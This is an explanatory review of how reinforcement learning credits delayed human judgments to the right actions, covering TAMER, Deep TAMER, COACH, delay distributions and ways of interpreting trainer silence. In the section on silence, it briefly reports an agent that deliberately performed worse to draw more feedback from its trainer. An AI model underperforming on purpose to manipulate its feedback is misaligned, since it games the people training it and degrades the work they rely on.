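# Crediting delayed human judgments to the right actions in long agent trajectories

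## Why a late judgment is hard to credit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely and low-scoring behavior less likely. The score often comes from a formula or an automatic check, but it can also come from a person who watches the agent or reviews its work and then approves or disapproves.

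A person's judgment of an agent's work nearly always arrives late. By then the agent has done other things, and the training procedure has to determine which of its earlier actions the judgment should strengthen or weaken. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide the credit for one success among the many decisions behind it. Psychologists who studied animal learning had earlier encountered the same difficulty, which they called the distal reward problem.

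### A car and a coding agent

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people train a simulated car that starts in a valley between two steep hills. The car cannot drive straight out, so it has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to reach the top. It chooses a new action about every 150 milliseconds. The person watches the screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. Suppose the car reverses up the left slope at just the right moment, and the person presses the approval key 0.6 seconds later. Four more actions have started in the meantime, and some of them may have been poor. The training procedure receives only the key press and its time.

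The other example is a coding agent, a language model that writes messages and calls tools such as a file editor or a test runner. A person asks it to repair a fault in a program. At step 3, the agent misreads the fault report and chooses the wrong file. It spends the next 37 steps doing competent work on that file. The person sees only the finished result and rejects it. Step 3 is the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success (the definition follows *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025)). Forty steps is not unusually long, since *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives a typical range of 10 to more than 100 turns for such agents. It also notes that under the simplest training methods, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

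### The update, and the one number that matters

A step is one action by the agent and the observation it leads to. For the car, a step is one 150-millisecond push, and for the coding agent, it is one message or tool call and its result. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with every situation, action and consequence in order. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in a given situation. In current systems, it is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called its parameters.

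A reward is a number that scores a single step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a whole trajectory or from a given step to its end. Many methods discount rewards by multiplying a reward *k* steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the tutorial Spinning Up, justifies this with the intuition that "cash now is better than cash later" and the mathematical reason that an infinite sum of rewards may not converge to a finite value. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) instead uses discounting to reduce noise, which introduces a bias against effects that take a long time to appear.

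The last term is the advantage: how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average in the same situation. Formally it is the difference between two expected returns,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where *Q(s,a)* is the return to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and then carrying on as usual, and *V(s)* is the return to expect from *s* when the agent simply acts as usual.

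A large class of training methods, the policy-gradient methods, then changes the parameters θ after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \times \text{credit} \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The learning rate α is a small number that keeps each change modest. The final factor, the gradient of the action's log-probability, is the direction to move the parameters to make the policy π more likely to choose that action in that situation. Positive credit moves the parameters in that direction, and negative credit moves them the opposite way.

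Suppose a simplified car has only two actions, left and right, and its policy in some situation has a single parameter θ, with the probability of "right" equal to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the two actions are equally likely. If the car goes right, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a credit of +1, θ rises to 0.05 and the probability of "right" rises to about 51.2%. A credit of −1 lowers the probability to about 48.8%, and a credit of 0 leaves it unchanged. Neither the learning rate nor the gradient depends on whether going right was a good idea. The person's judgment enters the calculation only through the credit, so if approval is attached to the wrong action, the update still makes the car more likely to take that action.

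*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) uses the trainer's feedback directly as the number that weights each action in the policy update. When rewards come from the environment, the standard options include the total return of the trajectory, the return from that step onward, and the advantage. Schulman and colleagues list these options, as does OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the tutorial. With exact values and no discounting, they all push the parameters in the same direction on average, but they differ in how noisy any single update is.

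Suppose the coding agent receives +1 if its work is accepted and −1 if it is rejected, with no other rewards. If each step is credited with the total return, a rejection gives all 40 steps −1. Counting only the rewards that come after a step is sensible in general, since an action cannot have caused what preceded it, but it changes nothing here because the only reward comes at the end. Discounting makes matters worse. With γ = 0.95, step 40 gets the full −1, while step 3, the decisive step, gets only about −0.15.

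The advantage works much better. Suppose the agent had a 75% chance of eventual acceptance before step 3 and a 5% chance after the mistake. The expected return drops from +0.5 to −0.9, so step 3 gets a credit of −1.4, and the 37 later steps share the remaining −0.1 as the chance of acceptance falls from 5% to zero. That is roughly how a sensible person would assign the credit. But the training procedure has to estimate the 75% and the 5%, often using only other trajectories with one verdict each.

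Giving −1 to every step in a failed trajectory is not wrong on average. Competent later steps will also appear in trajectories where step 3 went well, and there they will earn +1, so with enough trajectories the undeserved penalties average out. But Schulman and colleagues point out that the noise grows with the length of the task, because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it. Longer tasks therefore need more trajectories, which matters a great deal when every verdict takes a person's time.

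An action can also be good without earning credit in this sense. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small task in which the first move alone decides the outcome, so every later move is as good as any other and contributes nothing to the success. Steps 4 to 40 of the coding agent are similar in that they are nearly blameless and nearly irrelevant to the outcome. Even for step 3, "credit" could mean more than one thing. Zhang notes that the quantity depends on which alternative action one compares with and on how the run continues afterwards. Step 3 looks worse compared with an expert's choice than with the agent's own usual choice, which is the comparison the advantage uses.

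### Where the delay comes from

Part of the delay comes from the person, who has to see what happened, judge it and respond. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines delay as the time a user needs to evaluate and deliver feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues put the typical reaction time at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. For the robot they trained, which makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, that is a lag of 6 to 24 actions. For a car that acts every 150 milliseconds, it is one to five.

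Some systems avoid the delay by stopping the agent after every action and waiting for an answer. But Knox and Stone warn that slowing a simulation down can change the character of the task, and a helicopter cannot be paused in flight. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) also assumes that the agent cannot wait for feedback at each step. Human reaction time is short and fairly regular, so a designer can assume a probability for each possible lag and use this delay distribution to spread the credit for each judgment over a window of recent actions.

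A person watching an agent live can't react to a mistake until its effects show. If the coding agent picks the wrong file at step 3 and the first test fails at step 13, someone who watched every step might see no sign of trouble for ten steps. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, separates three moments in a failed run: the decisive error, the point after which the run can no longer recover, and the first visible evidence of failure. A live observer responds to the visible evidence, but the decisive error is the action that deserves the blame.

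This wait depends much more on the task than on the person, and it would remain even with a perfect feedback device. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) surveys systems that read a person's reaction from brain signals instead of key presses, which should make the timing more regular. But it cautions that reactions that build up over time, such as a reaction to an error that is hard to detect, may remain difficult to credit.

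In other cases the person could have judged earlier and did not. The reviewer of the coding agent could have read all 40 steps as they happened, but reading them is slow and expensive, and the reviewer cares about the finished work. Sometimes the person cannot judge earlier. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) compares the situation to a semiconductor wafer that fails its final test after a hundred fabrication steps, and gives examples where early inspection is impossible: a proof step that looks irregular may turn out to be valid in context, and some components can only be tested in the assembled product. The judgment can also come after the task ends. Had the reviewer accepted the code, the fault might have surfaced three weeks later in a customer's invoices.

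A slow key press probably comes within a second of the action that prompted it, so its timing helps identify that action, but the timing of a final verdict withheld in this way gives no such help. If a reviewer rejects the work at four o'clock instead of three, the later time doesn't point to a different step. Step 3 has to be identified from the content of the trajectory or by comparison with other trajectories. The simplest methods don't try to identify it and instead let every step share the verdict.

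### What a signal refers to, and what it already includes

Even if each judgment were matched to the exact action it concerned, the training procedure would still need information about whether the judgment already includes that action's later effects.

When the car reverses up the left slope, it moves away from the goal, so someone who scored only the immediate change in position would disapprove. A person who understands the task approves, because the reversal will provide momentum a second or two later. Knox and Stone base their method on this foresight. In their view, an attentive trainer has already weighed the long-term effects of an action, so the signal is a direct label on recent behavior, and the agent should not add up future signals as it would ordinary rewards. The agent then only has to assign credit within the short stretch of time before each press. This argument depends heavily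 on the trainer paying attention and being able to foresee the effects. Knox and Stone leave for future work the tasks in which results come late or part of the behavior is hidden from view.

Trainers also differ in what they mean by a press. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) distinguish three possibilities in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. The number may be a one-step reward, which scores only the immediate result, with future rewards to be added later. It may report whether the action matches the policy the trainer has in mind, with 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Or it may be an advantage, which compares the action with the agent's recent behavior, so the same action can earn praise from a trainer used to worse behavior and criticism from one used to better.

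The training procedure receives the same +1 in each case but should treat it differently. If the +1 for the reversal is a one-step reward, the procedure has to add the rewards that follow, since most of a maneuver's value may lie in what it makes possible. If the +1 already includes the person's estimate of what will follow, adding the later presses at best introduces noise and at worst credits the reversal with praise the person meant for something else.

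Which action a judgment concerns and which effects it covers are separate questions. A person who pauses the car and labels each action makes clear which action each label concerns, but it may still be unclear whether the labels account for expected later effects. The rejection of the coding agent's finished work covers every effect that had appeared by then, but does not identify the steps that produced them.

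### Judging the outcome or the process

Outcome-level feedback is one judgment of the final result, applied to the whole trajectory. The learner can read everything that happened at each step, as Emadi stresses, but has no label for whether any given step was correct.

Process-level feedback consists of separate judgments of individual steps or stages of a trajectory. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) defines it as covering every reasoning step, including the last one, which states the answer.

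The rejection of the coding agent's work is outcome-level feedback. So is the common practice of showing a person two complete attempts and asking which is better. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats this practice as an extension of outcome supervision because the comparison covers whole trajectories. Some feedback falls between the outcome and process levels, such as a label on every tenth step. The key presses for the car are process-level feedback, but although each one judges a specific stretch of the driving, there is no record of which stretch.

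## When people react and what they are reacting to

### How quickly people respond

The timing figures used in interactive training go back to laboratory psychology. In 1984 William Hockley timed people on two search tasks, looking for an item on a screen and deciding whether an item belonged to a set they had memorized. Knox and Stone relied on his results to work out how long a trainer takes to press a key.

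The response times Hockley measured have a long tail of slow responses, so he described each distribution as a bell curve combined with a tail. When people had to search through more items on the screen, the whole distribution shifted later, including the fastest responses. When they had to memorize more items, the fastest responses took about as long as before, but the tail got longer. If trainers behave in the same way, a crowded display should delay every key press, while a judgment that relies on memory should usually arrive on time and occasionally arrive very late. Occasional lateness is harder to correct for than a constant delay, because subtracting a fixed lag doesn't remove it.

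Based on these distributions, Knox and Stone assumed that nobody responds in less than 0.2 seconds, so a press can't concern anything more recent than that. In a separate line of work, *At Human Speed* (2018), which trained agents to play a fast fighting game under humanlike delays, also took 0.2 seconds (12 video frames) as the shortest plausible human reaction. It gives an average of about 0.25 seconds for things people see and somewhat less for things they hear, and adds that reaction time differs between people and shortens with practice.

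These are the times people take to notice an event, but a trainer also has to decide whether the event was good. MacGlashan and colleagues allow for this with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, which they cite from earlier work by Knox and Stone. A later paper, *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017), reports a delay within that range. People steered a robot with electrical signals from their muscles, and their response lagged the robot's movement by about 0.66 seconds. Approval may take longer than steering.

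The delay also varies within a session. *DQN-TAMER* assumes that it depends on the trainer's concentration and the complexity of the situation, so it treats the delay as random. The paper also found that feedback could do more harm than good when the learning procedure ignored the delay and treated every signal as a judgment of the present moment.

Brain signals arrive sooner because the person doesn't have to move a finger. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, when someone notices an error, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative peak after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive one after 200 to 500. For the simulated car, saving 0.3 seconds narrows the search by two actions. The signals are noisy, though. The peaks are clear in an average over many trials (185 in the survey's example), but a training system has to recognize each one individually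 and will often be wrong. Some learners tolerate these errors fairly well. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, for several of the participants, a robot trained on decoded brain signals eventually did about as well as one trained on a detailed reward formula, even where the decoding was poor.

With facial expressions, when people react matters less than what they are reacting to. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) filmed people watching an agent whose performance determined their pay. Human judges who tried to work out the rewards from the reactions had moderate success. But nobody in such a setting is trying to teach, whereas someone who presses a key at least means to comment on the agent. A frown may be about the last move, the money already lost or something unrelated to the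 task.

### Waiting to see what happens

All of these figures measure the delay from the event that prompted the reaction, which may be a consequence of the action instead of the action itself. For example, people who trained an agent to play a bowling video game often waited to see what the ball did.

In the example of the car between the two hills, two trainers with the same reflexes can approve of the same maneuver at very different times. One foresees the benefit of reversing and presses the key after 0.6 seconds, four actions late. The other waits two seconds to see the car climb the opposite slope and then takes the same 0.6 seconds to press, by which time about 17 actions have begun. One person may also do both, judging familiar moves at once and waiting to see the results of unfamiliar ones, so that the lags cluster around two values.

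A survey, *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024), describes the usual remedy as a delay parameter that points back to earlier steps, and credits Warnell and colleagues with a way to obtain the trainers' own delay distributions. These distributions improve on reaction times borrowed from a laboratory because lags recorded during training include the time trainers wait before reacting. But each distribution covers only the task it was recorded on, so one from bowling doesn't obviously apply to the car.

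Slowing the agent down removes much of the problem. In Knox and Stone's experience, a person can label each action when actions are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second. They had not looked for the exact threshold.

### Praise for something that hasn't happened yet

Every signal discussed so far has been about something the agent had already done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested whether this is true of real signals. Eighteen people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a video-game kitchen. Sophie could turn, pick things up, put them down and use them. The players couldn't give orders. They could only send positive or negative messages by dragging the mouse up or down, at any moment, while the robot carried on. If they clicked on an object first, the message was about that object. The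 instructions described both kinds of message as feedback.

Many players used rewards to give directions. For eight of them, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object the robot, Sophie, had last used. Fifteen of the 18 players also rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf when Sophie was facing the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with the object that would merit a reward, so these players almost certainly wanted the robot to pick it up.

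The learning procedure could not handle feedback about future actions because, like most such procedures, it credited each message to the action just taken. If Sophie had just turned towards the shelf, praise for the bowl strengthened the turn. Changing the delay distribution can't fix this, since any delay distribution assigns credit only to past actions. We can't tell from the experiment how common the problem is, because only messages about objects have a visible target. The general messages might nearly always have referred to past actions.

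Thomaz and Breazeal responded by giving players a separate way to direct the robot's attention. According to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of their 2008 paper *Teachable robots*, the robot then needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* kept a single channel and changed the learner instead. People scold a child or a dog that is about to do something harmful, so the paper redesigns Knox and Stone's training framework, TAMER, to let a robot learn from a reaction to what it apparently intends to do. This is attractive for safety because the robot can learn to avoid an accident without having one.

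The kitchen players also favored praise, with positive rewards making up 69.8% of the total on average. Most players already favored it in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have given up on criticism because the robot didn't visibly react to it. According to MacQuarrie's summary, the 2008 experiments give some support to both explanations. Praise and criticism evened out when players could reward the robot itself as well as the scene in general. When the robot responded to criticism by undoing its last action where possible, players felt less ignored and the robot learned faster.

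Generous praise is a problem for any method that adds up rewards. If an agent can keep returning to a spot where it once earned approval, it may score higher by going in circles than by finishing the cake. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents that treated human feedback as ordinary reward did fall into such loops.

### The virtual dog

The same action can receive opposite judgments even when a person responds to one action at a time, before the next one happens, and reacts only to what the agent has already done. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this in an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

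Participants trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green squares. The instructions described the dog as already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, with examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog avoided it but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−50) to praise and treats (+50), with "do nothing" at zero.

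The dog did not actually learn, because the researchers had programmed all three of its walks. In the first two it behaved as described, and in the third every dog took the alright route. The researchers then compared the feedback people gave for the first step of the third walk, a step that was the same for everyone.

| What the dog had done before | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
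|---|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green ("bad") | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Taken the detour ("alright") | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Taken the shortest route ("good") | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to praise the step, while everyone else tended to punish it. The bad-dog group differed significantly from each of the other groups. Feedback also varied a good deal within each group. In the bad-dog group, the median feedback was far above the mean, so a minority must have punished the step quite hard even though it was an improvement.

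MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people judge an action against the agent's current behavior, and they build a learning algorithm, COACH, on the idea that feedback resembles the advantage. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. An alright dog that takes its usual detour is doing no better or worse than usual, so the advantage of its first step is zero, yet people gave it −18.3. The good dog had got worse, so if feedback followed the advantage, it should have received the harshest feedback. Its mean was milder than the alright dog's, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. People seem to have compared the step partly with what the dog used to do and partly with what it ought to do.

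Either reading is a problem for a learner that stores judgments and averages them. If people praised a detour early in training and criticized the same detour later, their judgments would nearly cancel out, and the agent would learn to treat the detour as almost neutral.

### When nothing comes

Most actions in a fast task receive no feedback. A silent trainer may be content, deliberately withholding praise, tired, looking elsewhere or finished. Because silence is ambiguous, Knox and Stone chose to learn nothing from it. Their trainers' behavior supported this choice, since most of the people who taught an agent to play Tetris stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could make it play any better.

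Several studies have found that people give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this is expected if people judge an agent against its current behavior, since a good action stops being an improvement once the agent takes it every time. They concede that fatigue would produce the same pattern. In the kitchen study, however, feedback rose over the first three quarters of training, and players explained that they gave more once they realized it was helping. The agent's behavior can also prompt more feedback. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which an agent deliberately performed worse whenever its trainer stopped giving feedback. The agent received more feedback, but its performance suffered.

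Ignoring silence is safe but wasteful if a trainer's silences follow a pattern. A dog trainer who hands out treats and never punishes is communicating something by keeping the treat. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, turned this into a probability model. The trainer first decides whether the action was right, and makes a mistake with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ⁺ if the action seemed right and μ⁻ if it seemed wrong. That gives

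$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-.$$

Take a trainer who misjudges one action in ten, and an action that is as likely to be right as wrong before the trainer responds. What silence then implies depends entirely on the trainer's habits:

| Trainer's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Chance that the action was right, given silence |
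|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, rarely punishes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Responds to nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Punishes, rarely rewards | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% |

An explicit reward raises the chance to 90% under all three habits, so silence from a consistent trainer is only slightly weaker evidence than a reward.

Loftin and colleagues found that trainers' habits do differ. Their participants taught a cartoon dog to chase off rats that arrived from the edges of the screen, one every two seconds. In the first two studies, which used volunteers, trainers mostly rewarded and seldom punished in 125 training sessions, responded to both right and wrong actions in 93, and mostly punished in only six. Responding to both was far more common among paid workers on Mechanical Turk, who did so in 151 of 178 sessions with the dog and in a similar share when a robot, a snake or an arrow replaced it.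 Some of the volunteers came from dog-training communities, and the paid workers earned a bonus for a well-trained agent, so either background or money could account for the gap. Whatever the reason, a designer can't assume that all trainers share one habit. An agent that mistakes a trainer who mostly rewards for one who mostly punishes will interpret every withheld reward as approval.

Their second algorithm, I-SABL, therefore estimates during training how often the trainer stays silent after right and wrong actions. It uses cases where explicit feedback has already made the right action fairly clear, then applies the estimate to cases where the trainer has given only silence. In their user studies, the algorithms that modeled silence needed less feedback than ones that treated feedback as a number to maximize. A later version, in *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential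 Tasks* (2019), makes the chance of praise or criticism depend on the action's advantage instead of on whether it was right or wrong.

A designer can also tell trainers what silence will mean. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) reports an experiment by Cederborg and colleagues in which the instructions told trainers whether the agent would take silence as positive or negative. The agent performed well only if it interpreted silence the same way. Such instructions clarify what an attentive trainer means by silence, but they don't help when the trainer has looked away. They also work much better for the rat-chasing dog, which takes one action every two seconds, than for the car. The car acts so often that even a trainer who pressed a key every second would leave most of its actions without a signal of their own.

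## Spreading one signal over a window of recent actions

Knox and Stone divide each signal from the trainer among the agent's recent actions, in proportion to how likely each action is to have prompted the signal. The credit window is the period containing those actions. Later researchers have widened the window, replaced it with a fixed delay, or slowed the agent down until it hardly needed a window.

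### How TAMER divides a key press

In Knox and Stone's framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the agent learns to predict the trainer's approval. Its model, Ĥ(*s*, *a*), estimates the signal the trainer would give for action *a* in situation *s*, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Training this model requires examples of actions paired with signals, but a key press doesn't come paired with an action.

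Knox and Stone start by assuming that each press concerns exactly one action. They admit that this will sometimes be wrong, but they expect little harm from it because neighboring actions share the credit anyway. They then choose a delay distribution, drawn as a curve *f* over the possible lags. The credit for an action is the area under this curve over the time the action lasted. If action *i* began *t*ᵢ seconds before the press and ended *t*ᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, then

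$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx.$$

The credits add up to 1 because each is a probability. A credit of 0.375 means there is a 37.5% chance that the press was about that action.

For the car between the two hills, Knox and Stone treated every lag from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely. The curve is then flat with a height of 2.5, and an action's credit is 2.5 times the number of seconds it spent inside that range. Each action lasts 0.15 seconds, so a press that arrives just as one action ends gives the last four actions these credits:

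| Action began | Action ended | Time inside the range | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s before the press | at the press | none | 0 |
| 0.30 s before | 0.15 s before | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.45 s before | 0.30 s before | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.60 s before | 0.45 s before | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

In the earlier example, the trainer pressed the key 0.6 seconds after the car began its well-timed reversal. The reversal is therefore in the bottom row, and the actions after it get the other 0.625 of the credit. If the trainer had waited another two seconds to see the car climb the opposite slope, the reversal would have been 2.6 seconds old and would have received no credit.

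Knox and Stone discard any action old enough for its credit to be close to zero, so the agent keeps only a short history. For the car, they discard actions that ended more than 0.6 seconds ago.

When a press arrives, TAMER updates the model. A list of numbers φ, called features, describes each situation and action, and the model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. TAMER blends the features of the recent actions according to their credits, predicts a signal for the blend, and corrects the weights **w** by the error:

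$$\bar\varphi = \sum_i c_i\,\varphi_i, \qquad \mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \alpha\,(h - \mathbf{w}\cdot\bar\varphi)\,\bar\varphi,$$

where *h* is the trainer's signal and α is the learning rate. Suppose that all the weights start at zero, each of the four actions has a single feature of its own with the value 1, and α is 0.1. A press of +1 then raises the four predictions by 0, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.0375. One press barely separates the reversal from its neighbors. But if the trainer keeps approving of reversals, and different actions surround them each time, the reversal gains more than any one neighbor.

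Nineteen people trained the car in Knox and Stone's experiment. On average, their agents consistently beat a conventional learning program tuned for fast learning. They also beat a second program, tuned for longer training, over the first five attempts, and did about as well as it after that. The five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the second program. A rough guess at the delay was evidently good enough for this task, though Knox and Stone report no comparison with other windows.

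### Good and bad actions in the same window

With a linear model, the prediction for the blended features is the same as the credit-weighted average of the separate predictions. TAMER therefore minimizes a single error for the whole window:

$$L_{\text{TAMER}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(h - \sum_i c_i\,\hat H(s_i,a_i)\Big)^2.$$

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the linear model with a neural network that could learn from screen images. They also changed the error, so that each action in the window has its own:

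$$L_{\text{Deep TAMER}} = c_i\,\big(\hat H(s_i,a_i) - h\big)^2.$$

(Their paper prints TAMER's error with the square in the wrong place. The version above follows Knox and Stone's algorithm.)

TAMER's error is zero when its predictions for the actions in the window average out to the signal, even if they differ widely from one another, whereas Deep TAMER's errors are all zero only when every one of those predictions equals the signal. This difference matters when a window contains both a good action and a bad one.

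Suppose that the trainer presses the key four times, and each press is credited to a window of two actions, one half each. A window with two good actions gets +1, and a window with two bad actions gets −1. The other two windows each contain one good and one bad action. The trainer reacts to the good action in one (+1) and to the bad action in the other (−1). The predictions that minimize TAMER's error are +1 for the good action and −1 for the bad one. Deep TAMER's are +0.5 and −0.5, because each action is also trained on a signal meant for the other. The agent would still choose correctly, because it picks the action with the higher prediction.

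TAMER's error causes its own problems when trainers respond selectively. Suppose a trainer presses only twice, giving +1 to a window with one good and one bad action, and −1 to a window with two bad actions. TAMER's best fit gives the bad action −1 and the good action +3, because the mixed window must average +1. An equally good action that the trainer praised on its own would get only +1. Deep TAMER gives the good action +1 and the bad one about −0.33, so it exaggerates neither value but rates the bad action too high. If the bad action only ever appears next to the good one and the trainer only ever praises, both methods rate the two actions equally, assuming both predictions start at zero.

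Warnell and colleagues suggest that separate errors better reflect the idea that a signal applies to individual actions, but they didn't test the effect of separate errors on their own. TAMER failed to learn the game they used, which they attribute mainly to its linear model. Deep TAMER also stores past signals and trains on them repeatedly, while TAMER uses each signal only once.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes another way to use the credits, which is to label each action with the sum of its shares of every signal that follows it. After a single +1, the car's last four actions would have the labels 0, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Three quick presses would make the labels roughly three times as large, so the agent would learn from the number of presses as well as their sign.

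### The bowling comparison

Nine people each spent 15 minutes training a Deep TAMER agent to play Atari Bowling. About 20 times a second, the agent chooses whether to move up, move down, release the ball or do nothing. Once the ball is rolling, the player can make it curve only once. After training, all nine agents played at least as well as their trainers, and six played better.

Warnell and colleagues assumed that every lag between 0.2 and 4 seconds was equally likely. The 0.2-second limit comes from their description of the method; their account of the comparison uses 0.28 seconds, but the difference is too small to matter here. With the 0.2-second limit, each signal is divided among about 76 actions, which get about 1.3% of the credit each.

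They compared this with the results of eight trainers whose agents used Gamma(2.0, 0.28), a distribution that Knox and Stone had given as an example. It peaks at 0.28 seconds and has 87% of its area below one second, which is a reasonable description of how long people take to react to something they have just seen. The agents trained with the flat distribution still did better, and Warnell and colleagues think this is because trainers waited to see how many pins fell. The throw or curve of the ball that mattered had usually happened 2 to 4 seconds before the signal.

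The gamma curve has only about 0.6% of its area between 2 and 4 seconds, or 1.2% if it is shifted to start at 0.2 seconds, while the flat distribution has about 53% there (54% with the 0.28-second limit). For a throw 3 seconds before the signal, the flat distribution gives about 300 times as much credit as the unshifted gamma curve. The gamma curve assigned nearly all of the trainer's praise to actions the agent took after the ball was out of its control.

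The comparison involved only 17 people and one game, and bowling suits a wide window unusually well. Nothing the agent does after the throw and the one permitted curve affects the ball, so most of the 76 actions are irrelevant and crediting them by mistake does little harm. A window of the same width would cover about 25 of the car's actions, many of which affect whether it gets up the hill.

### Guessing the delay wrong

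In practice a designer never knows the true delay distribution. *DQN-TAMER* tested the effect of guessing it wrong, using a simulated trainer so that the researchers could set the delay. The agent moved through a small maze, and the trainer gave +1 for each move towards the goal and −1 for any other move. The signal arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. The learning procedure assumed that each of these delays had a probability of one third.

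The researchers also tried reward shaping, adding each signal to the reward for the agent's current action. This agent learned better than one with no human feedback when the signals arrived without delay, but the advantage disappeared when they were delayed.

The table gives the average shares of each signal that would reach the action the trainer meant and its neighbors under four ways of assigning credit. The researchers used the first two.

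| Way of assigning credit | Intended action | One step later | One step earlier | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the current action | 30% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| One third to each of the last three actions | 33% | 23% | 30% | 13% |
| In proportion to the true delay probabilities | 46% | 24% | 24% | 6% |
| All to the action one step back | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0% |

Spreading the credit evenly gives the intended action barely more of it than ignoring the delay does. The main benefit is that no neighboring action gets more credit than the intended one. When the agent ignores the delay, the next action gets twice as much credit as the intended one, so praise for a good move followed by a bad one mostly teaches the agent to make the bad move.

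The DQN-TAMER agent learned well despite the wrong guess, but it also had the advantage of learning from the maze's own rewards in a separate model. It adds the two models' predictions to choose an action, and gradually reduces the weight on the model trained on human feedback. The guess was also only mildly wrong, since every real lag fell inside the assumed window. The gamma curve in the bowling comparison was a much more serious mistake because it almost excluded the real lags.

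### A continuous rating with a fixed delay

In the table, assigning the whole signal to the action one step back works best because one lag is much more common than the others. This is also the simplest method, since a designer picks one delay and moves every signal back by that amount. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* reports that designers usually choose the delay by trial and error. MacGlashan and colleagues use a fixed delay in COACH, and add eligibility traces to pass some of the credit to older actions.

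When the lag varies a lot, a fixed delay will probably assign each key press to the wrong action. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) instead has trainers give a rating by hovering a mouse over a scale, which the program reads at every step. Such a rating often changes slowly, so a small error in the delay would still give most actions nearly the right value. The errors are concentrated at the moments when the trainer's opinion changes, which may matter most.

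Zhang and colleagues moved the ratings back by 2 seconds in a version of the bowling game and by 1 second in two maze games, one about finding treasure and one about catching an opponent. They chose these delays after trying the system themselves. Fifty people without prior training then had 10 minutes to give feedback. The bowling results were similar for all methods. In the maze games, agents trained by the 15 people with the best scores on a set of cognitive tests had success rates up to 30 percentage points higher than agents trained without human feedback, and up to 50 points higher than agents trained with an updated version of Deep TAMER. With all 50 trainers, the lead over Deep TAMER was up to 40 points.

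We can't tell from these results whether a fixed delay is better than a window, because GUIDE also learns from the games' own rewards, which the Deep TAMER agents didn't use, and its trainers could give finer ratings. Some evidence suggests that one delay doesn't suit everyone. In the game about catching an opponent, trainers with faster reflexes produced better agents. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these trainers' ratings matched the right actions more closely.

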